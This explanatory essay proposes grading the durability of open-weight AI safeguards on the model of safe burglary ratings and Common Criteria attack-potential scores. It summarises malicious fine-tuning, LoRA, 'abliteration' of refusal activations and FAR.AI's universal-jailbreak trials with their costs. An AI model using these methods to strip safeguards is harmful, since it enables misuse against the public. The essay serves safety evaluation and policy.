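# Burglary ratings, attack-potential scores and FIPS 140 levels as models for grading the durability of open-weight AI safeguards

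## Why grade how long a model's safeguards last?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download, run and change. Developers often build safeguards into the weights before publishing them, so that the model declines to help with a nerve agent or a computer virus, or lacks the knowledge to do so. Anyone who has the weights can then try to remove those safeguards. A safeguard's durability is how much tampering it withstands before the model is both harmful and still useful.

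Makers of safes and security hardware have a similar problem, since a thief with the product in hand and enough time will usually get in. Three certification schemes therefore grade how much attack a product withstands. UL, an American testing company, issues burglary ratings that state how many minutes a safe held out against named tools. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products, evaluators add up points for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires. FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, sorts their physical protection into four levels, from an ordinary casing up to circuitry that erases the keys when it detects tampering. A durability rating for an AI model would similarly state which attacker, with what means and budget, a safeguard withstood.

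### Safeguards and tampering

In refusal training, the most familiar safeguard, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests in general, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. Unlearning targets that knowledge. The developer trains a finished model further to make it bad at, for instance, questions about enhancing viruses, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Filtering removes dangerous documents from the training data so that the model never learns from them. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model kept ignorant of biological threats can still answer questions about them when the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper with the question.

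Tampering means changing a model's weights or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while answering) to defeat a safeguard. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on harmful examples to remove a safeguard is called malicious fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs much less because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the user trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), and runs the model with W + BA in place of W. That leaves about 65,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for attacking open-weight models in a standard way, names LoRA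 as one reason tampering is getting easier. Another is "abliteration", in which the user finds the pattern of activations that accompanies refusing and deletes it, without any training.

### What a downloaded model keeps

A company that hosts a model on its own servers sees every request. It can screen questions and answers with separate filters, check who its customers are, ban those who misuse the model, and withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which outside testers found too flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, and these may help an honest business, but users can choose not to run them.

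Hosted models can also be tampered with. Some of the attacks that Casper and colleagues cite used the fine-tuning services that companies sell to customers. But the company can monitor such a service and shut it down. Once someone has downloaded a model, the only protection left is what the developer put into the weights.

How long safeguards last matters more as open models get better. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Hacking skills that companies now restrict with filters and account bans may therefore be available in a downloadable model within a year.

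In November 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and the Chinese model developer Z.AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for deciding when to release weights. It sorts models into three zones. A green-zone model is safe enough to publish even allowing for malicious fine-tuning. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model. A yellow-zone model poses a tolerable risk provided that certain mitigations are in place. Open weights are a problem here because the standard mitigations (identity checks, limits on inputs and outputs, and oversight of how customers deploy the model) all require users to access the model through the developer.

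They argue that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. Residual risk, the risk left after mitigation, therefore depends largely on whether that training survives when somebody trains the model further. "Only" is a little strong, since elsewhere in the framework they call data filtering one of the most durable defences available, and its effects are also in the released weights. But the argument applies equally to any safeguard in the weights.

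It also shows that a durability rating could affect only the release of models that are acceptable with their safeguards intact but unacceptable without them. The rating makes no difference if a model would be harmless without safeguards or is too dangerous even with them. Suppose two models in the affected group score identically on ordinary safety tests, but a student could strip the safeguards from one in an afternoon, while the other would occupy a well-funded team for months. A reviewer who tests only the released versions can't tell the two apart.

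In the meantime, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers treat estimates of residual risk as more uncertain for open weights than for hosted models, set a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities, and consider releasing in stages. Z.AI released its own GLM-5.3 this way. Selected security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights last. These measures are sensible, but they don't give reviewers a scale for rating how durable a safeguard is.

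### Three kinds of certificate

A security certificate can mean at least three things. A pass mark for construction certifies how the maker built the product, for example that the casing has a tamper-evident seal or that the training data was filtered. A pass mark for a test certifies that the product passed a fixed set of tests. A grade of resistance gives the resources a specified attacker needed to defeat the product, or the resources with which the attacker failed. People easily mistake either pass mark for a grade of resistance.

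The nearest published pass mark for AI models comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation that attacks models to find their weaknesses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets out a Minimal Standard for Safeguards and reports a trial of it on hosted models in the summer of 2026. The researchers assembled jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's refusals, from 67 publicly known ingredients and similar ones of their own. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or cyberattacks. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They found 63 for Grok 4.5 from 1,000 random combinations, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They stress that meeting the standard does not guarantee that a model is secure.

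The same trials also produced something closer to a grade of resistance. Finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These costs are meaningful because the attacker (random search through a known toolkit), the means (fixed prompts) and what counts as failure (75% of requests) are all specified. But Timm and colleagues tested only closed models, and only by prompting, so the costs don't measure resistance to tampering with the weights.

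For open weights, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a mathematical definition of what a grade of resistance would have to promise. Take a released model θ, an attack A that fine-tunes it on a harmful dataset, and an error threshold ε. The hitting time τ(θ; A) is the number of training updates the attack needs before the model's average error on the harmful dataset falls to ε. A certificate is a lower bound on that number, calculated from some property of the released model:

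B ≤ τ(θ; A) for every attack A in a stated family.

A certificate is "attack-relative" if the family of attacks contains only one, and "robust" if it contains more, in which case the bound has to hold against the fastest of them. Readers therefore can't interpret a certificate of 300 updates unless its issuer has named the threshold and the family of attacks.

Rosati and colleagues then show why passing a test of how a model is built cannot replace such a bound. A model that contains no information from the harmful data can still learn it quickly. In a language model's attention layers, which work out how the words in a text relate to each other, multiplying one set of weights (the "queries") by some number and dividing another set (the "keys") by the same number leaves their product, and therefore the model's outputs, unchanged. But it changes how far each training update moves the model,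 and therefore how fast the model relearns. Because the information content also stays the same, no bound calculated from it alone can exceed the hitting time of the version that relearns fastest.

Rescaling was enough to nearly close the gap in relearning between a published pair of models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The runs were short and used plain gradient descent, and the mathematics does not carry over automatically to the optimisers that many attackers would use. Filtering may well provide real resistance in other settings. But "the developer filtered the data" only describes how the model was built, and someone still has to attack the model to find out how much resistance the filtering provides.

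### Why a number of steps is not a grade

Researchers mostly report durability as a number of fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the model's weights once after it processes a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues put the best defences at several hundred steps when outsiders attack them, although the inventors of defences often report thousands. "Withstands hundreds of fine-tuning steps" is not yet equivalent to a burglary rating such as "withstands thirty minutes with power tools", despite the similar wording.

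A step is not a fixed amount of work. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) attack models with batches of eight texts of up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) each, or at most about 16,000 tokens a step. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a well-known test of data filtering ran to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, which is 30,000 tokens a step. So 500 steps in *TamperTest* use fewer tokens than 280 steps in the data-filtering test. A large number of steps is also not necessarily expensive, as the post puts the likely cost of those 10,000 steps at about $200.

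A step count also leaves out the attacker's effort and skill. Hossain and colleagues allow 40 attempts at finding good training settings for each attack on each model, and a count of the steps in the best run omits the other 39. In the FAR.AI trials, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% when an experienced attacker chose the ingredients. Those attacks used prompting rather than fine-tuning, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio for tampering, but a rating that omits the attacker's skill could hide a difference of that size.

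Someone who runs a model on their own machine may be able to get past its safeguards without fine-tuning it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a conference paper, argues that manipulating prompts or internal activations takes far fewer resources, and that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is therefore an incomplete notion of tamper resistance. A safeguard might withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps and still fail against one of these other attacks.

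The meaning of failure is the least settled of all. Suppose an attack wrecks the model, so that it no longer refuses anything but can't produce a useful answer either. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model complies with more harmful requests while largely keeping its general abilities, so in their scoring the safeguard has held. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply a safety score by a capability score at intervals during the attack and add up the results:

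tamper resistance = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt, where t is the number of steps so far.

When capability collapses, so does the product, and the same event counts against the model. It is defensible to count collapse either for or against a model. A research group comparing defences wants models that stay useful. A reviewer worried about misuse might welcome a model that stops working when an attacker tampers with it, much as the buyer of a key-storage device wants it to wipe its keys when somebody drills into it. But the two scores can't go on the same label, because they treat collapse in opposite ways.

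### Has anyone issued such a grade?

As of early December 2026, no standards body or testing laboratory appears to issue a durability rating for open-weight models, and nobody seems to have published a full proposal for one. The closest existing measure is probably Dahlgren and Muhamed's score, which gives each of eleven models a single number, but it is a research metric based on attacks of 500 steps. Hossain and colleagues scored 21 models against nine attacks without turning the results into grades, and they write that the field has no standard approach to evaluating tamper resistance. The research organisation RAND has a scale of numbered security levels for model weights, but it concerns protecting them from theft, which is irrelevant once the developer has released them publicly. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, has publicised free risk scorecards for AI models,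 but these are general ratings to help companies choose a model.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for when to release advanced models openly, and proposed tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. Such tiers need a way to express how well a model's safeguards hold. This is difficult partly because the robustness of safeguards is still hard to evaluate reliably, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

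*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against its own four criteria for evaluating such models. One family met all four, and most met none. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks before releasing it, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. But Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that the company applied its own internal framework without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

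## How are safes rated in minutes?

Safes differ in how long they take to break into, what resources a break-in requires and what evidence it leaves, as Blaze (2004) explains in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*. UL's labels give the time and the tools separately, while European ratings combine them into a single score.

### Reading a UL label

UL tested its first safe against burglary in 1923. Its current rules are in the *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), or UL 687, published by ULSE, the part of UL that writes standards. They divide safes with combination locks into ten classes, all but one of which are named with codes. TL means that the safe resisted tools, TRTL torches and tools, and TXTL torches, explosives and tools. The number in the code is how many minutes the safe resisted (15, 30 or 60). Testers attack only the door and front face unless the code includes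 X6, which means that they attack all six sides.

A TL-15 safe has withstood 15 minutes of attack with tools on its front. TL-30, TRTL-30 and a separate class for deposit safes also cover only the front. The other six classes are TL-15X6, TL-30X6, TRTL-15X6, TRTL-30X6, TRTL-60X6 and TXTL-60X6. A TXTL-60X6 safe has withstood an hour's attack that included explosives. *Underwriters Laboratory Safe Testing*, a page by the dealer Safe and Vault Store, gives the amount as eight ounces of nitroglycerin.

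JCK, a trade magazine for jewellers, lists the ten classes in order of increasing protection and places TL-15X6 above TRTL-30. That order is debatable, because a TRTL-30 safe resists attack for twice as long and also resists torches, though only at the front. It is probably the better choice for an alcove with thick concrete walls, and the worse one if a burglar can get behind it.

### What the testers do

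Higher classes permit more powerful tools. According to *UL Rated Safes*, by the manufacturer American Security, testers attacking a TL-15 safe may use hammers of up to eight pounds, pry bars up to five feet long, half-inch drills, carbide bits, grinding points, picking tools and devices for applying pressure. For TL-30 they may also use abrasive cutting wheels and power saws. The two ratings therefore differ in more than time, since a TL-15 safe might not survive even 15 minutes against a power saw.

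Two testers attack the safe, and they know far more about it than most burglars would. They study the manufacturer's drawings and, according to American Security, have about 20 minutes to plan. Safe and Vault Store says they can also take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works. It lists more than fifty types of attack and says the testers usually try two or three, which they choose based on what they know about the product. The rating therefore depends partly on how well they identify the safe's weak point.

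UL Solutions' *Testing Looks for Easy Way to Rob an ATM* (2019) describes a similar test of a cash machine's container, under a related standard. Two technicians first inspected the lock, hinges and door from the inside, because burglars sometimes have inside help. They then attacked the container with an eight-pound sledgehammer and electric drills, breaking several bits. They knocked some screws out of place, which dislodged the internal locking device, and the door opened in under 11 minutes. A container that fails like this goes back to the manufacturer for redesign.

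For a TL-15 or TL-30 safe, entry means opening the door or making a six-square-inch hole, slightly smaller than a credit card, through the door or front face. American Security's *What Level of Protection Is Right for You?* gives this as the label wording. Dealers' pages are not always reliable on such details. Safe and Vault Store's page first gives the hole as 6" square, which would be 36 square inches, and later as two to six square inches.

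The minutes are net working time, so the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe and stops when the testers change a drill bit or step back to look. American Security says that a five-minute test can easily take ten minutes or longer. Leaving out the pauses makes results easier to compare, because long pauses don't improve a safe's result. But it also leaves out some protection. American Security builds its safes from layers of different materials so that an attacker has to keep switching tools. Each switch would delay a burglar but adds nothing to the measured time.

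The label also gives only a minimum. A safe that is still closed after 30 minutes passes, and nobody needs to find out how much longer it would have lasted.

TL-15 and TL-30 safes must also meet construction requirements. The body has to be equivalent to at least an inch of steel, the lock must have its own UL listing, and a safe under 750 pounds must come with anchoring instructions. American Security also mentions a five-minute attack on the body, apparently to check that a body made of other materials matches the inch of steel. A "thirty-minute safe" has therefore shown thirty minutes of resistance only at the front, and the protection on the other sides depends mostly on how the maker built them.

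### The five-minute rating

Many products called gun safes are residential security containers, which UL tests under a different standard, UL 1037. UL Solutions' *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (2017) explains that until 2016 they all took the same test, a five-minute attack with common hand tools. That test is now level one and is carried out by one technician. At level two, two technicians have ten minutes and more aggressive tools, including high-speed carbide drills. Level three also lasts ten minutes, but the tools are still more aggressive, and the container must resist a hole of two square inches instead of six.

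The five-minute test is easier to pass than the TL-15 test in ways that the number of minutes doesn't show, so a five-minute container isn't equivalent to a third of a TL-15. According to American Security, the level-one tester works alone, with hammers of no more than three pounds and drill bits of no more than a quarter of an inch, and has to make a hole at least four inches across. That is about twice the area that counts as entry into a TL-15.

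The door test for level two is close to the one for TL-15. American Security lists the same tools, crew size and hole size for both, so the attacks differ mainly in length, by five minutes. The bodies are very different, because a level-two container needs only 12-gauge steel, about a tenth of an inch thick, while a TL-15 safe needs the equivalent of an inch.

### Resistance units

In Europe, safes are graded from 0 to X under EN 1143-1, a standard from the European standards body CEN that also covers cash machines and strongrooms. The current edition is CEN's *Secure storage units* (2019). Department of Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition, including the tool tables used for the figures below. Both editions require the same scores for each grade of safe.

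Testers calculate a resistance value for each attack:

V = (Σt × c) + ΣBV

Σt is the total time in minutes that the testers used tools on the safe. The tool coefficient, c, is the highest coefficient of any tool in the attack, measured in resistance units (RU) per minute. ΣBV is the sum of the basic values of all the tools. The testers round the result up to a whole number of RU. One RU is the resistance equivalent to one minute's use of a tool with a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0.

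The coefficient reflects noise, smoke, fumes and anything else that makes people more likely to notice the burglary. It rises from 5 for the lightest category of tools through 7.5, 10 and 15 to 35 for heavy machines that testers may use only on strongrooms and their doors. The basic value is a fixed amount that reflects the difficulty of obtaining a tool, getting it to the site and knowing how to use it. It is 0 for a small screwdriver and at least 245 for a core-drilling machine of up to 11 kilowatts.

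Suppose that testers attack a safe with an electric hammer (coefficient 10, basic value 25) and a chisel bit (basic value 4). After eight minutes they have made a hole large enough for what the standard calls partial access, meaning that a test block about 12.5 centimetres across passes through it. The score is

8 × 10 + 25 + 4 = 109 RU.

In a separate attack with the same tools they need 14 minutes for complete access, which means getting a block about 35 centimetres across through the hole, or opening the door to a width of at least 30 centimetres. That gives

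14 × 10 + 25 + 4 = 169 RU.

Grade III requires 80 units for partial access and 120 for complete access, and grade IV requires 120 and 180. If the scores from the two attacks are the lowest that the testers can achieve, the safe is grade III. To reach grade IV, it would have had to last 9.1 minutes in the first attack and 15.1 in the second.

| Grade | Partial access (RU) | Complete access (RU) | UK insurance benchmark |
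|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | €9,000 |
| I | 30 | 50 | €15,000 |
| II | 50 | 80 | €26,000 |
| III | 80 | 120 | €51,000 |
| IV | 120 | 180 | €88,000 |
| V | 180 | 270 | €146,000 |
| VI | 270 | 400 | €219,000 |

The scale continues to grade X, at 900 and 1,350 units. The insurance sums come from an annex to the Malaysian edition, which evidently prints them in thousands.

Testers must choose the attack they expect to score lowest, which may not be the fastest. The highest tool coefficient applies to the whole attack, so ten minutes with light hand tools (coefficient 5) and one minute with a category D machine (coefficient 15) score 11 × 15 = 165 units before basic values are added. Multiplying each tool's time by its own coefficient would give only 65. The rule makes some sense for noise, because one minute of machine noise can be enough to alert a neighbour.

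In European tests, the clock also stops when the tool leaves the safe, but time spent freeing a stuck tool or briefly lifting an electric hammer to change its angle still counts. Time spent clearing away debris does not. When testers swing a hammer with both hands, the timekeeper calculates the time from the number of blows. Each direct blow counts as one second with a lighter hammer and two with a heavier one, up to a limit of 250 blows per attack. A tired tester therefore can't improve a safe's score by swinging slowly. CEN nevertheless acknowledges that the results and repeatability of manual tests depend on the team's skill.

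### Minutes or points?

ESSA's *Burglary Standard Concepts*, a white paper from a European security industry association, draws on more than 50 burglary standards and sorts them by what changes from one class to the next. In some, the attack gets longer, and in others, the testers get more tools. Standards that use a "risk concept" instead weight each tool by how likely a burglar is to use it, given the noise, risk and knowledge involved, and add up the result in units. UL 687 combines longer attacks with more tools, while EN 1143-1 uses the risk concept.

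Weighting is useful because it distinguishes between attacks that take equally long. Getting into a safe in eight minutes with a small screwdriver would score 8 × 5 = 40 units, against 109 for eight minutes with the electric hammer and chisel bit. The lower score seems right, because a burglar can carry a screwdriver in a pocket and use it quietly.

But an owner can't work out the attack time from the score. An attack worth 109 units could be eight minutes with the hammer or nearly 22 with the screwdriver, and only the test report would show which. The weights also assume one kind of place, although noise is a serious problem for a burglar in a flat above a shop and hardly matters in an isolated warehouse. Given minutes and a list of tools, the owner can judge how much noise matters where the safe will stand.

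A European grade without a suffix doesn't cover every kind of attack either. The explosives test is optional, and a safe that passes has the letters EX after its grade. The testers detonate a charge inside the safe and then attack what is left with tools. A grade V safe needs 14 units for partial access after the explosion, compared with 180 in the ordinary test. Other suffixes cover core drilling, gas explosions in cash machines and, since 2019, an additional set of tools.

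### Insurance and alarms

Insurers use the ratings to decide how much they will cover. In JCK's article from around 2000, David Sexton of the insurer Jewelers Mutual advises jewellers to ask their insurance company which safes it accepts for a given value of stock before buying one. He says a jeweller with $500,000 of stock who expects to reach $1 million might buy a TRTL-30X6 straight away instead of a TRTL-15X6. One maker's TL-15 and TL-30 safes cost between $2,000 and $10,000, while its TRTL-30X6 safes cost $30,000.

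Between grade 0 and grade VI, the European benchmark for the insurance sum grows about 24-fold, while the units for complete access grow about 13-fold. The Malaysian annex doesn't explain the difference, and it leaves the actual sum to the owner and the insurer. The difference may be partly because higher grades also come with better locks, with two locks from grade IV upwards.

For the owner, the minutes matter because they give somebody time to arrive. A safe protects its contents if

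time to break in > time to raise the alarm + time for help to arrive.

Suppose an alarm goes off as soon as a drill touches the door, and guards need 20 minutes to get there. Going by the labels, a TL-15 safe would give way five minutes before they arrive, while a TL-30 would hold for ten minutes after. CEN requires safes from grade III upwards to have a hole for an alarm cable or some other provision for connecting an alarm. Without a response, the rating only measures how long the burglar will be busy, and nobody responds to an attack on a downloaded AI model.

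Real burglaries usually take longer than the tests. The security experts JCK consulted thought a typical burglar might need three or four times as long as the testers. Blaze gives a more extreme example from the separate ratings the US government uses for its own safes. Some of these safes are rated at zero minutes against forced attack, yet opening one outside a laboratory may take an hour or more. Owners can reasonably treat the difference as a safety margin, but they shouldn't count on all of it, since a burglar with inside help may know almost as much as the testers did.

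### What the rating does not promise

Blaze argues that a TL-30 rating does not guarantee that a safe will last at least 30 minutes, because an attacker may have better tools or a technique that the testers did not know about. The rating is not a useful maximum either, since few burglars will ever work under conditions as favourable as the testers'. He regards the ratings as guidelines, mainly for comparing one safe with another.

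The rules themselves leave some gaps. The TL-30 test does not include cutting torches, and the back of the safe needs only an inch of steel or its equivalent. The UL (2004) standard for vault doors has classes from 15 minutes to two hours and includes attacks with torches, but it does not cover explosives or the thermal lance, a burning metal bar that cuts through steel.

Ratings in minutes largely exclude opening the lock without damaging it. Under EN 1143-1, testers may not pick or manipulate the lock, which needs its own certificate under another standard, EN 1300. American locks have separate ratings too. When Blaze was writing in 2004, most commercial safes had "Group 2" locks, which someone with the right training could open by feel without leaving any evidence. According to American Security, TL-15 and TL-30 safes now need either an approved electronic lock or at least a "Group 2M"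 lock, which should resist an expert for two hours. Electronic locks can fail in other ways. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a researcher who could open a widely used model with no special hardware.

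## How does Common Criteria score the effort an attack takes?

European safe testers combine the time and tools an attack takes into one score. Common Criteria evaluators do much the same for products such as passport chips, SIM cards and payment terminals, but they also count the attacker's skill, inside knowledge and access to the product. The total, in points, is called the attack potential.

### Who tests what

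*Strengthening Cybersecurity with Fixed Time Cybersecurity Certification of IT-Products* (2022), a brochure from the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, describes the three parties to a certificate. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, states what security the product provides and commissions a testing laboratory. The laboratory plans and runs the tests, then sends the certification body a report and a recommendation. The certification body checks the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue the certificate.

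The certificate covers a "target of evaluation", which may be a whole product or a clearly defined part of one. A laboratory might evaluate a bare chip first and a payment application running on it later, relying on the chip's certificate for the parts underneath. A bank couldn't judge from the chip's certificate alone whether the application is secure. The applicant also writes a "security target", which describes the product's security features and the environment where people will use it.

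### Five factors

An annex to Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out the general scoring method. The evaluator scores an attack on five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to two weeks 2, up to a month 4; then 3 more for each extra month up to four and 2 more for each of the next two, which makes 17 at half a year; anything longer 19 |
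| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient attacker knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and hardware and can devise new attacks. Several experts score higher than one only if the attack needs expertise in entirely different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

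Knowledge of the target means information about this particular product. It is restricted if the developer shares it with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive if only certain teams inside the company have it, and critical if only a few individuals do.

The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies the attack uses up. Access is easy if the attacker needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, and difficult if they need at least a month or at least a hundred copies. A downloaded AI model would score zero on this factor. If the window is too short for the attack to work, the evaluator rules the attack out without adding up any points. This happens, for example, when a device changes its key every week and the attack takes two weeks.

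Standard equipment includes anything an attacker can easily download or buy. Several hundred PCs linked over the internet count as specialised equipment. Bespoke equipment is very expensive, specially made, or so specialised that its suppliers control who gets it.

Attackers can often substitute one factor for another, for instance by hiring an expert to save time. The table omits motivation, which affects how likely an attack is and how much an attacker would invest in it. According to Common Criteria, motivation is hard to translate into a probability of attack, except at the extremes, and hard to relate to the value of what the product protects.

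The annex says that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Evaluators can also choose values between those in the table. For example, an attack that uses up twenty copies might get two or three points for window of opportunity instead of one or four.

The annex includes a short example. Users of a computer terminal choose a code of four to six digits, with no digit repeated and no runs such as 3456. In the worst case the code has four digits, which leaves

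10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possibilities,

because there are seven rising runs and seven falling ones. On average, an attacker has to try half of them, or 2,513. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong attempts, but it resets the count every five minutes, so a patient attacker can try five codes every five minutes without ever locking it. At 60 codes an hour, the attack takes about 42 hours. It needs no skill, inside knowledge or special equipment, and nobody controls access to the terminal. The score is one point, for taking longer than a day. That is far too low for any rating, even though the lock looks like a reasonable defence.

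### From points to levels

Applicants choose one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Higher levels require more resistance to attack and a more thorough search for weaknesses. At the lowest levels, evaluators look mainly for weaknesses that are already public. At level 3, they also study the developer's documents for anything that looks suspicious, and at levels 4 and 5 they follow a plan that covers all the design evidence.

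The evaluators list possible attacks, score each one and test those that need testing. The product fails if any successful attack scores fewer points than the chosen level requires. The table shows the thresholds. Smartcards have their own thresholds because evaluators score them with a different table of factors.

| The product resists attackers with | Cheapest successful attack, general method | Cheapest successful attack, smartcards | Level |
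|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0–9 | 0–15 | None |
| Basic attack potential | 10–13 | 16–20 | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 14–19 | 21–24 | AVA_VAN.3 |
| Moderate | 20–24 | 25–30 | AVA_VAN.4 |
| High | 25 or more | 31 or more | AVA_VAN.5 |

The band names are easy to misread because the two methods use them differently. The general methodology labels an attack of 20 to 24 points "High" because carrying it out takes an attacker with High potential. A product that fails against such an attack resists only Moderate attackers. In the methodology's example, a product claimed to meet AVA_VAN.5 fails because an attack worth 21 points succeeds. The smartcard table instead names the attackers the product resists, as the table above does for both methods.

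A product can also be certified at AVA_VAN.3 with a weakness the evaluators know about, provided that only attackers with at least Moderate potential could exploit it. Common Criteria warns that several weaknesses may deserve a lower rating together, even if each scores well individually, because one can make another easier to exploit.

### The smartcard version

Under the EU's certification scheme for Common Criteria, laboratories score smartcards according to *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and informed by the experience of manufacturers and laboratories. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added version 2 of the document to the scheme's list of applicable documents. Version 2 has applied to certifications started since 29 December 2025, while those already under way could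 continue with the earlier version. The February 2025 text of version 2 carries an outdated notice that it is a draft and not yet legally binding. ENISA's web page for the document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), now lists a final text of version 2 as the applicable one.

The main difference from the general method is that evaluators score every attack twice, once for identification and once for exploitation. Identification is the work of devising the attack and showing that it succeeds, and it produces a step-by-step script. Exploitation is the work of repeating the attack on another card using the script, which evaluators assume somebody else does. ENISA explains that companies relying on certificates need to know how much effort each takes, because the script might appear on the internet.

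| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public information | 0 | 0 |
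| | Restricted information | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive information | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical information | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ information | 9 | Not practical |
| Access to the target | Under 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Several kinds of bespoke | 7 | 8 |
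| Open samples | Public or not needed | 0 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

The number of samples replaces the window of opportunity, since attackers can usually buy cards and work on them for as long as they like. They may need many cards because an attack often destroys the card or works only occasionally. Difficult packaging around the chip can add up to two points for identification and up to four for exploitation.

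The category of a piece of equipment depends mainly on its purchase price. Equipment is standard up to €10,000, specialised between €10,000 and €200,000, and bespoke above that. A high-end graphics card, which people also use to fine-tune AI models, is standard. Evaluators may reconsider a bespoke rating if attackers can rent the machine.

"Not practical" means that an attack would be useless to an attacker, and it automatically gives a rating of High. For elapsed time, this depends on what happens after the theft. An attack that takes a week achieves nothing if the card's owner reports the loss and the bank cancels its keys within days, but an attack that takes a year may be worthwhile if the card contains keys that the whole system shares. ENISA suggests three to five years as a general limit, because a generation of cards usually lasts that long.

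The number of samples at which an attack becomes impractical depends on how many cards the manufacturer makes. For n cards, identification becomes impractical at n/(1 + (log n)²) samples, up to a maximum of 2,000, and exploitation at n/(1 + (log n)³), up to a maximum of 500. For 20,000 cards, the thresholds are 1,025 and 248 samples.

### A worked example

Suppose that an expert wants to make a chip skip a security check by firing a laser at it. They have to find the right spot and the right moment, which takes them a little under a month. They use documents that the manufacturer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, fewer than ten cards, and a laser workstation that counts as specialised equipment. Identification scores

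3 (under a month) + 5 (expert) + 2 (restricted knowledge) + 3 (specialised equipment) = 13.

The script tells the next attacker where and when to aim. That person needs a similar workstation, but only proficient skills and less than a day. The restricted documents don't count again, because the script contains whatever mattered in them. Exploitation scores

3 (under a day) + 2 (proficient) + 4 (specialised equipment) = 9.

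The sum is 22, so if this is the lowest-scoring attack that works, the card resists attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential. Under the general method, with unlimited access to cards, the attack scores 4 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 4 = 17, which puts the card in the same band.

Making an attack slower to repeat improves the card's rating more than making it slower to discover. If the expert had needed six weeks to devise the attack, identification would gain two points, and the card would stay in the same band with a total of 24. If each repeat took two weeks, exploitation would gain three points, and the card would reach Moderate with a total of 25. This seems sensible, because somebody has to devise the attack only once, but criminals may want to repeat it on thousands of cards.

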